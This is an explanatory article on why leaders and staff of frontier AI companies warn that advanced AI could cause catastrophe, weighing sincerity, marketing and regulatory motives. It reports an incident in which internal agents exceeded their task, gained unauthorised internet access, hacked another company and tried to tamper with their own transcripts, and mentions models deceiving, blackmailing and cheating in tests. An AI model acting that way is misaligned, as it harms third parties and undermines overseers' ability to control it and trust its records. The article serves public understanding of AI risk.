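# Fear of advanced AI inside AI companies: what leaders say, what it serves, and how the public and governments respond

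## What are AI companies afraid of, and why is their fear disputed?

Frontier AI companies are the firms that train the most capable general AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and a few others. Leaders and staff at several of them say the technology they are building could kill everyone. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". More than 350 researchers and technology executives signed it, according to ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger estimated the chance of this at more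 than 10% within a decade.

The same companies are growing at a pace with few precedents. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about fourteen times as much as in the same period of 2025. Both it and OpenAI continue to build and sell stronger models. Many outsiders find it hard to reconcile this with the companies' stated fear. Some conclude that the fear is a sales pitch or an attempt to win favorable rules. Others believe the fear is sincere and ask why the companies continue the work.

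### How the companies make money, and why they need so much of it

A frontier company's product is a model, a very large network of numerical parameters. Developers run the model on enormous quantities of text, code and images, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each mistake, so the model's behaviour is not written by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to produce, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also notes that developers cannot fully predict how the finished model will behave.

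The companies then sell individuals subscriptions to the model and sell access to businesses that build it into their own work. Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public, shows this business unusually clearly. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the number of business customers worth more than $100,000 a year each at 11,900, up from 950 in September 2025. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half the revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those three companies also compete with Anthropic for users.

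Anthropic's largest expense is computing, on which it spent $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, when it earned $11.6 billion. Its $80.7 billion loss for the half-year was mostly an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. The operating loss was $693 million, so the business nearly covers its operating costs at present. It needs outside money because it reserves computing capacity years before it knows whether customers will pay for it. Tully counts seven such contracts worth $630 billion, of which Anthropic must pay 70%, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts total commitments at roughly $800 billion and third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the $441 billion equals about six and a half years of revenue.

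Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026, and observers expected its share offering to raise another $100 billion. Investors who pay such sums are betting that future models will do far more than present ones. Much of the suspicion arises because companies that warn of overwhelmingly powerful future models are making the same prediction their investors are betting on.

### Superintelligence, alignment and recursive self-improvement

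Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A widely cited version of this definition, on a reference page from IEEE, the engineers' association, specifies "virtually all" domains, so a program that beats everyone only at chess or at proving theorems does not qualify. Nobody has built a superintelligent system. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include OpenAI and Anthropic staff, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some research debugging tasks that experienced human researchers can complete.

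Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Training can go wrong in ways that nobody notices at the time, and Bengio and colleagues describe two experiments in which it did. In one, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but wasn't the one the researchers intended. In the other, human feedback made systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, without making the answers right more often. The worry about superintelligence is that the same kind of error might be impossible to correct in a system that people can no longer outwit or easily check.

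Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the term recursive self-improvement both to an AI that improves its own files and to one that builds an entirely new system. Under the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people, many AI agents and automated tests can all take part in the process, provided that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

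AI already does some of the work of developing AI. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, which show that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI carries out by itself, with people supervising only in broad outline, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Whether progress accelerates depends on whether better AI expands the automated research workforce faster than new discoveries get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists express this balance as a number, r. Progress fades if r is below 1, holds steady if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, based on historical data from three subfields. If r stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else got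 in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's worth of today's progress would take around five weeks.

Several obstacles could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Experiments need computing power, training needs data, and some tasks may resist automation. A large training run can also take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. The paper concludes that productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that AI researchers remain split over the risks and timing, and that many reject the idea of an explosion altogether. The companies are nevertheless trying to automate their research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making recursive self-improvement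 the company's core business plan.

### The feared routes to catastrophe

Misuse by people is the easiest danger to picture. A model with enough knowledge of biology to help a vaccine laboratory also has enough to help someone make a weapon. Making the model perfectly obedient to its user would not prevent this, because the user is the one trying to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. They say it is hard to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work still protects people.

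Most of the argument is about loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. This can happen only if the systems are able to undermine oversight, tend to use that ability, and have been deployed with enough access to do harm. In their February 2026 assessment, they judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities. They also reported that experts disagree about the risk. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

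People who fear advanced AI can point to an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 internal agents (AI systems that act on a computer with little supervision) to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without authorisation, hacked into the AI startup Hugging Face for private information and attempted to tamper with their own transcripts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concedes that nobody was hurt and that the damage was minimal, but he fears that a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could, in six to twelve months, take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. The incident supports only part of this forecast. It is decent evidence that agents will sometimes overstep their task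 when they find a way to do so, but weak evidence that they could hold out against people determined to shut them down. Some observers also pointed out that staff had switched off some guardrails for the test.

AI development that outruns human oversight makes both other dangers worse. If recursive self-improvement compresses years of progress into months, legislators and safety researchers have less time to respond. Defences may also speed up less than threats. Chan and colleagues give the example that AI could speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture the vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. Inside the companies, as staff hand over more of the research to AI, they have fewer chances to notice problems and eventually lose the expertise to recognise them. A misaligned system could also pass its faults on to the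 successor it helps to build.

People in the field often reduce these fears to a single figure, p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The figures measure different things. Hubinger's "more than 10%" refers to extinction within a decade. Amodei's 25%, which he gave to Axios in 2025, refers to things going "really, really badly", which could mean something short of extinction. No one has a method for checking such numbers against experience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

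### Three separate questions

Arguments about these warnings tend to mix up three questions that need separate answers: whether the warning is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether the speaker benefits from it.

A company's warning can be true or false, sincere or insincere, and profitable or unprofitable for the company, and all eight combinations are possible. Suppose a company that operates a dam tells the town below that the dam may burst. If an engineer has found a crack, the company believes the engineer, and the town pays for the repair, the warning is true, sincere and profitable. If the company has to pay for the repair, the same warning loses it money. If the engineer misread a gauge and the company empties the reservoir in good faith, the warning is sincere but false, and the company loses a season's electricity sales. If a sales manager who thinks the dam is safe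 invents a crack to win a repair contract, and the dam turns out to have one, the warning is true but insincere.

Some participants in the AI debate separate the question of whether AI is dangerous from the question of what motivates the industry's warnings. The digital rights group Fight for the Future, in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), distrusts nearly everything that the industry's "self-interested billionaires" say but still holds that the technology is dangerous. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, addresses the danger and regards extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed. Most of the public dispute, though, is about motive, and the rival accounts of it follow.

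One explanation is that companies warn of danger as marketing, because the warnings make their products seem powerful. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that such stories generate press coverage and impress investors. Serazio (2026) adds in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that they work as a pitch whether or not anyone intends it.

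According to the capture explanation, companies warn of danger to get rules that favour them over rivals. If governments decide that only a few large, well-connected firms can handle such a dangerous product, the leading firms keep the market.

The sincerity explanation is that the speakers say AI could kill everyone because they believe it. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that leaders such as Amodei voiced the fear before they had companies to promote, and that researchers with no company ties share it.

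These accounts overlap more than their advocates acknowledge. In Serazio's view, a person can believe a warning and also profit from it. Proving either sincerity or a profit motive would not establish whether the warning is true. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, raises an objection that does not depend on motive. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), she objects that talk of extinction draws attention away from dangers that already exist, such as the military use of AI to kill people.

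### Who is speaking

Statements attributed to AI companies can come from very different speakers. Executives address customers, investors, regulators and their own staff at once, so almost anything they say about danger has some commercial effect. They know this invites suspicion, and Amodei writes that Anthropic's advocacy has brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. Executives also have the power to change what the company does. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, observes that an employee who fears the technology must decide whether to stay or leave, while a chief executive must decide whether to slow down.

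Employees have less control over the company's message and often know the systems first-hand, but many own shares and so also have a stake in the company's valuation. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that executives soften in the press the fears they express in private. If he is right, executives understate their alarm in public, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the fear were marketing.

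In a legal document, the company makes the statements and its lawyers choose the words. US securities law makes a company liable for misleading statements and omissions in a share offering, so the lawyers have a reason to list every conceivable hazard and describe each one drily. By Nolan's count, Anthropic's S-1 has about 94 pages of risk factors, which describe what could make the investment lose value. Mowshowitz complains that they mention existential risk only briefly. Such passages are much better evidence of what the lawyers thought the company had to disclose than of what anyone who works there expects to happen.

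## What have company leaders said about the danger since 2014?

In October 2014 Elon Musk, an early investor in the AI company DeepMind, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. He compared developing it to "summoning the demon". Nobody yet knew how to build the machines he was talking about. By 2026 he owned a company that trains some of the most capable models in the world, and he was endorsing a competitor's call to slow their development.

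### Early warnings and the statement of 2023

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) recalls that he left biology for AI in 2014 because he expected AI to speed up medical research. By 2016 he was working on the risks, but he found no easy answers and wondered whether to be in the field at all. Such doubts are convenient for a chief executive to recall, but his work on the risks is public. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which hardly discusses extinction. Its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter.

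The public argument grew quickly in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter, signed by Musk, asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei has since said that he thinks a pause made little sense at the time because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. He argues that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

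In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement on extinction that Altman and Amodei signed. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed it too, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement put extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war, but it gave no probability or date and proposed no remedy. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, explained that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. The brevity attracted signatories who would never have agreed on a plan, and it allowed executives to sign without having to change anything.

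### More talk of benefits in 2024 and 2025

Over the next two years Amodei turned to the benefits. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a world in which AI has gone well, with rapid progress in medicine, economic development and peace. In it he called what he expects the companies to build "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that has been much repeated. He meant millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each able to work alone for days or weeks.

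In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei wrote that he had wanted to give people something inspiring to fight for, which he thought both enthusiasts and safety advocates had failed to do. He also wrote that worry about AI had peaked in 2023 and 2024, and that by 2025 opportunity was driving many political decisions instead.

Amodei's emphasis had changed by 2025, but there is little sign that his beliefs had. That year, when optimism was in favour, he told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which doesn't fit very well with the idea that executives simply followed the fashion.

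### Amodei's case against "doomerism"

Amodei's 38-page essay *The Adolescence of Technology* is the fullest statement of the danger by the head of a frontier company. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), whose reporters saw the essay before publication, presented it as a warning of "civilization-level damage". Amodei was more guarded, writing that nothing in the essay was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", and that if people act decisively and carefully, "our odds are good".

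Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027 and working ten times as fast as everyone else. A national security adviser would want to know whether they were hostile. The adviser would also worry that terrorists might hire them, that a dictator or a company might use them to seize power, and that even peaceful ones might put everyone else out of work. The last danger Amodei lists is the side effects of so much change at once. Some of these dangers could cause human extinction, but most of the bad outcomes he describes would leave many people alive.

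Amodei disagrees with people on both sides of the debate about loss of control. Some believe that AI cannot turn against people, because developers train it to do what people ask and it has no source of hostile impulses. In a footnote, he names Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, as someone he understands to hold this view. He answers that models have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests, so training evidently does not guarantee obedience.

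Others believe that disaster is inevitable, or close to it. They argue that because power is useful for almost any goal, a model trained on many different tasks would learn to seek power in general, carry the habit into the real world and eventually take control from people. Amodei thinks they mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for a proof. Anthropic's research suggests to him that models pick up a wide range of humanlike personas from the text they are trained on, and that later training selects among these. It also suggests that models do not pursue one narrow goal with perfect consistency.

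His own fear is that training produces strange behaviour for many different reasons. Some of that behaviour will be persistent and some will be destructive, and a sufficiently capable system that combined the two could threaten everyone. A model might take a moral argument to an extreme and decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals. Or it might conclude that it is in a video game that it can win only by eliminating all the other players.

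Amodei uses the word "doomerism" for the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, for a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about the risks. He complains that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent during the peak of concern in 2023 and 2024, using language borrowed from religion and science fiction and calling for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He says this caused a backlash that left the subject politically polarised. The criticism is a little awkward because his own examples include a computer that exterminates humanity because it thinks it is playing a game. He has much the same catastrophe in mind as the people he criticises, but they are more certain of it and want governments to do more.

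In January he favoured only limited rules, mainly requirements that companies disclose their tests and safety practices, while everyone learned whether stronger rules were justified. He thought there was "a decent chance" that much more significant action would eventually be needed, but he wanted stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger first. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on. But he thought democracies could slow down slightly if they denied those countries advanced chips, using part of their lead to build AI more carefully.

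### From disclosure to binding rules

By June Amodei had decided that disclosure was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed laws would probably have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. He changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. He writes that it "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and proved beyond doubt that AI models matter to national security. His main evidence for the danger therefore also makes his own company's product look impressive.

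The proposal itself is specific. Amodei takes as his model the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outside testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers:

- help with cyberattacks
- help with biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated research that could make the other three worse

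Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block a model's release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk, but only on those four grounds. The law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

Amodei thinks stricter measures may be needed, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems become more like material for nuclear weapons than like aeroplanes. In June he declined to ask for those measures, saying "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves".

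He also rejected the view of others in the industry that AI had a public relations problem and needed "better marketing". He wrote that people worry about AI because they correctly see that the risks are real, "not because AI CEOs have been insufficiently Panglossian". In the same essay, he denied trying to be a "prophet of doom". He was discussing his forecasts of job losses, though critics sometimes apply the phrase to his views on extinction.

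### Altman's change of tone

Until the summer of 2026, Altman sounded much less worried than Amodei. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes him as a leading proponent of AI acceleration. His tone changed after the Hugging Face incident in July. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He then said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". He also told reporters he had discussed the need to do so with White House officials.

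The incident explains the change better than fashion or competition does, because it embarrassed OpenAI and Altman had to account for it. But it doesn't show how much Altman's own views changed, because an executive whose systems have just broken into another company has good reason to sound shaken, whatever he thinks privately.

Altman's reason for slowing down also differed from the one Amodei would soon give. Altman wanted society to have time to "harden around" new abilities, for example by fixing vulnerable software before attackers exploited it. That kind of delay helps against misuse and clumsy accidents, but it would do much less about a system its own developers could not control.

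### The call to slow down

In January, Amodei called substantially slowing the technology untenable. On 12 September, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which he asked every frontier company to treat as if it had happened to them.

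Amodei defines pacing narrowly. Companies would keep training models and making technical progress, but take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He also answers his own objection from 2023 by arguing that researchers now have something to study, because current models can act for long periods, deceive people and attack computer systems. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment.

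His plan has three steps, and each depends on more people than the one before:

1. **Evaluators inside the companies.** Outside experts would get the access of an ordinary employee, so that they could check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whether or not anyone else joined.
2. **Coordination within democracies.** Companies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
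3. **Coordination with authoritarian governments.** Democracies would seek agreements with them as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

In this essay, Anthropic committed on its own to letting inspectors in. The slowdown comes under the second and third steps, which require other companies and governments to take part, so the essay promises less than its headline may suggest. Amodei's reason is that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

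Other leaders responded within hours. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a commentary hostile to Anthropic, adds Hassabis. If that is correct, the heads of four competing frontier companies endorsed the same general idea on the same weekend. Agreeing with a general idea is easy, though, and some of these men have dealings with one another. Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya read the essay as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.

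On 23 September Amodei and Altman warned the United Nations Security Council about the danger of AI. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes Altman as saying, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Amodei said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". He asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do and to set common standards for testing. Altman asked for international standards and for fast, accurate reporting of incidents. Both men also praised the technology's benefits and asked that no single company or country hold all its power.

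Altman and Amodei went further at the UN than Amodei had in his essay. In ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), Amodei promises that Anthropic "will slow down as much as necessary" to make sure each release is safe, without mentioning what competitors do. Altman denied that OpenAI was in a race that kept it from slowing down, and said it had slowed down alone before. These promises are hard to test because each company decides for itself what "necessary" means. Both companies had released new models since calling for a slower pace. Directly after his warning about humanity as a whole, Amodei also told the council that Anthropic believed it had the best record in the industry at preventing such risks.

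In November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit went further than his request in June, when he had asked only that testers look out for automated research. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

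Amodei argued for that belief less fully than for the proposals. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a largely principle-by-principle commentary, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei opens each essay with AI's great potential and asserts, without much argument, that everything will turn out well if people do their jobs. This is a fair criticism of the introduction. Amodei lists choices that affect the risk, such as how carefully developers train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He then says that the right choices can make the risks "very small", which does not follow from the list.

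### What the p(doom) figures measure

Several leaders have also given a p(doom). The best-known estimates come from interviews, conference appearances and social media posts, and the speakers rarely defined their terms.

| Speaker | Date | Figure | Event | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2023 | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation | None given |
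| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | About 10–20% | AI ends humanity | None given |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | July 2025 | "Non-zero", with no number | Not defined | None given |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | The next decade |

The table doesn't show whether Amodei or Hubinger is more worried, because their estimates cover different outcomes. Amodei's 25% is the probability that things go really, really badly, which includes extinction but also outcomes that leave people alive, such as a dictator using AI to make his rule permanent or an engineered disease killing millions. His probability of extinction alone could be 20% or 1%. Hubinger, the only person in the table who does not run a company, gives at least a 10% chance of extinction alone.

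The estimates also cover different time spans, and Amodei gave none for his. A 10% risk within ten years is much more urgent than the same risk spread over a century. People easily lose such details when they repeat the numbers. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) correctly quotes Hubinger's words about the next decade but then describes the estimate as a chance of destruction by 2030, which shortens the period by about six years.

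Shendruk's stronger point is that a number like 10% sounds scientific, as though the speaker had data that other people lack, and lends authority to what would otherwise be a wild claim. These figures are personal judgements, but we can still learn something about the speaker from them. Saying the risk is "more than 10%" rules out the view that extinction is a remote possibility, so it is more informative than saying AI "could" kill everyone, which rules out almost nothing.

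Amodei now seems uneasy about putting a single number on the risk. In November he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what people do. This is compatible with his earlier estimate of 25%. Suppose the risk were 2% if companies and governments acted carefully and 48% if they did not, and suppose both were equally likely. The overall risk would be 25%, even though good choices could make it very small. The overall figure doesn't show that difference, which matters more than the average to anyone deciding what to do.

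### Leaders who reject or play down the danger

Not all industry leaders share the fear. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train frontier models. At a technology conference in Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. He said Amodei thinks AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this. Huang argued that safe technology comes from developing it in the open, where other people can examine it, as in medical research. This argument is reasonable for many kinds of flaw but less reassuring about misuse, because anyone who can examine a model may also be able to download it and turn it into a weapon.

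LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025, has made the most developed case against the fear. In 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He argued that language models predict text without understanding the physical world and cannot really reason or plan. He wrote that researchers need some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before anyone worries about controlling superintelligence. He also argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. In his view, people have that wish because they evolved as a social species, and engineers have no reason to build it into a machine.

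The part of this case that relies on the models being weak has become much less convincing. In June 2026 Amodei noted that AI now did most of the programming at the big AI developers, though four years earlier it could hardly program at all. LeCun's point about motives remains more convincing, since nobody has shown that a model comes to want power for its own sake as it becomes more capable. But the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems to score higher on a test, suggests that a machine can do harm without that motive.

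Executives at Meta have become more cautious. In 2017, Mark Zuckerberg called people who promote doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". In a public letter in July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence was in sight and would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Most of the letter was about giving everyone a personal superintelligence, and he did not mention extinction.

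Scott signed the 2023 statement, but six months later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, played down the urgency. Smith saw no chance of AI more powerful than people within a year and thought it would take many years, if not decades, but he wanted safety brakes on AI systems that control critical infrastructure. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced that it would pursue "humanist superintelligence", his term for very capable systems designed to stay within limits and under human control. He was more optimistic than Amodei about the technology's direction, but he treated loss of control as a real engineering problem.

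## What do employees say, and does it match their leaders?

Employees of frontier companies were publicly criticising their employers well before 2026. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Spokesman-Review reported their complaint that AI companies have "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight. They asked the companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism, and not to punish people who go public after internal complaints fail. They argued that whistleblower laws gave them little protection because those laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried them was legal.

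OpenAI used to press departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused. He said the money he gave up would have equalled at least 85% of his family's net worth, according to The Decoder. In May 2024, after press reports, OpenAI said it would release former staff from the promise, but the terms had been in use for years. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment research, did not publicly acknowledge until 2026 that he had signed the standard agreement, though he disputes what critics say about its legal effect. The silence of people who left OpenAI before mid-2024 is therefore poor evidence that they were content.

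Later departures were more public, but they weren't all about extinction. In one week of February 2026, at least four prominent people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI resigned publicly, according to Tech Brew (2026). Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote of "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI and said he planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it was putting advertisements in ChatGPT.

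### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They added that society may need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow the whole frontier together. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

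The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not mention extinction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly supports the statement and thinks the drafters left the danger ambiguous so that more people would sign. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% could sign it as comfortably as someone who puts it at 50%.

Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed. So did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. akrolsmir's first-day copy of the signatory list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously absent.

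Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reprints, compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of people who list each company as their employer on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These shares are rough, and the one for Google DeepMind is probably too high because the signatories from Google include people outside DeepMind, such as a security officer at Google Cloud, while the workforce figure of 10,219 is far too small to cover all of Google. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is too large for such errors to explain. It fits Anthropic's reputation for hiring people who worry about AI, but Anthropic's staff also knew that their chief executive had signed.

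The statement was also not independent of OpenAI's management. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The statement is good evidence that many employees were willing to support a cautious request that their leaders also supported, but much weaker evidence of what they would have written by themselves.

The comments some signatories added are more revealing. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming intelligence explosion to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment there, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. But Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary and wanted a plan in case it was. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training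 were easier to find, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

### Objections to the statement

The most common objection was that the signatories could just stop. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collected several versions of it, including one from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who mocked the signatories for begging the government to halt work they were doing themselves. The objection is unfair to a junior engineer, whose resignation would slow almost nothing, but much fairer to the chief executive and the several founders and chief scientists who signed. As The AI Daily Brief pointed out, they could at least have proposed a date or some draft criteria. A signatory at OpenAI who writes as Vie McCoy replied that the statement asked the government to do what companies cannot do on their own. That is true of a worldwide slowdown,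 but each company can still decide how fast it develops AI.

Other critics suspected the large companies of trying to shut out newcomers, or asked why China would wait. The policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that a global body would leave America more vulnerable without constraining China. The AI Daily Brief argued that the signatories knew pacing without China had no chance and should have said so.

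Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, made the opposite complaint, that the statement was too mild. He welcomed its plain admission that automated research might escape control. But he found it absurd to open by saying that a good future is "not guaranteed" when experts are arguing about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is nearer 10% or 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it. He also doubted that "security measures" could restrain a superintelligent machine, and wanted the signatories to ask for an option to stop. Mowshowitz also preferred Soares's wording, but thought many people would not have signed a statement that included the word "stop".

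### September 2026

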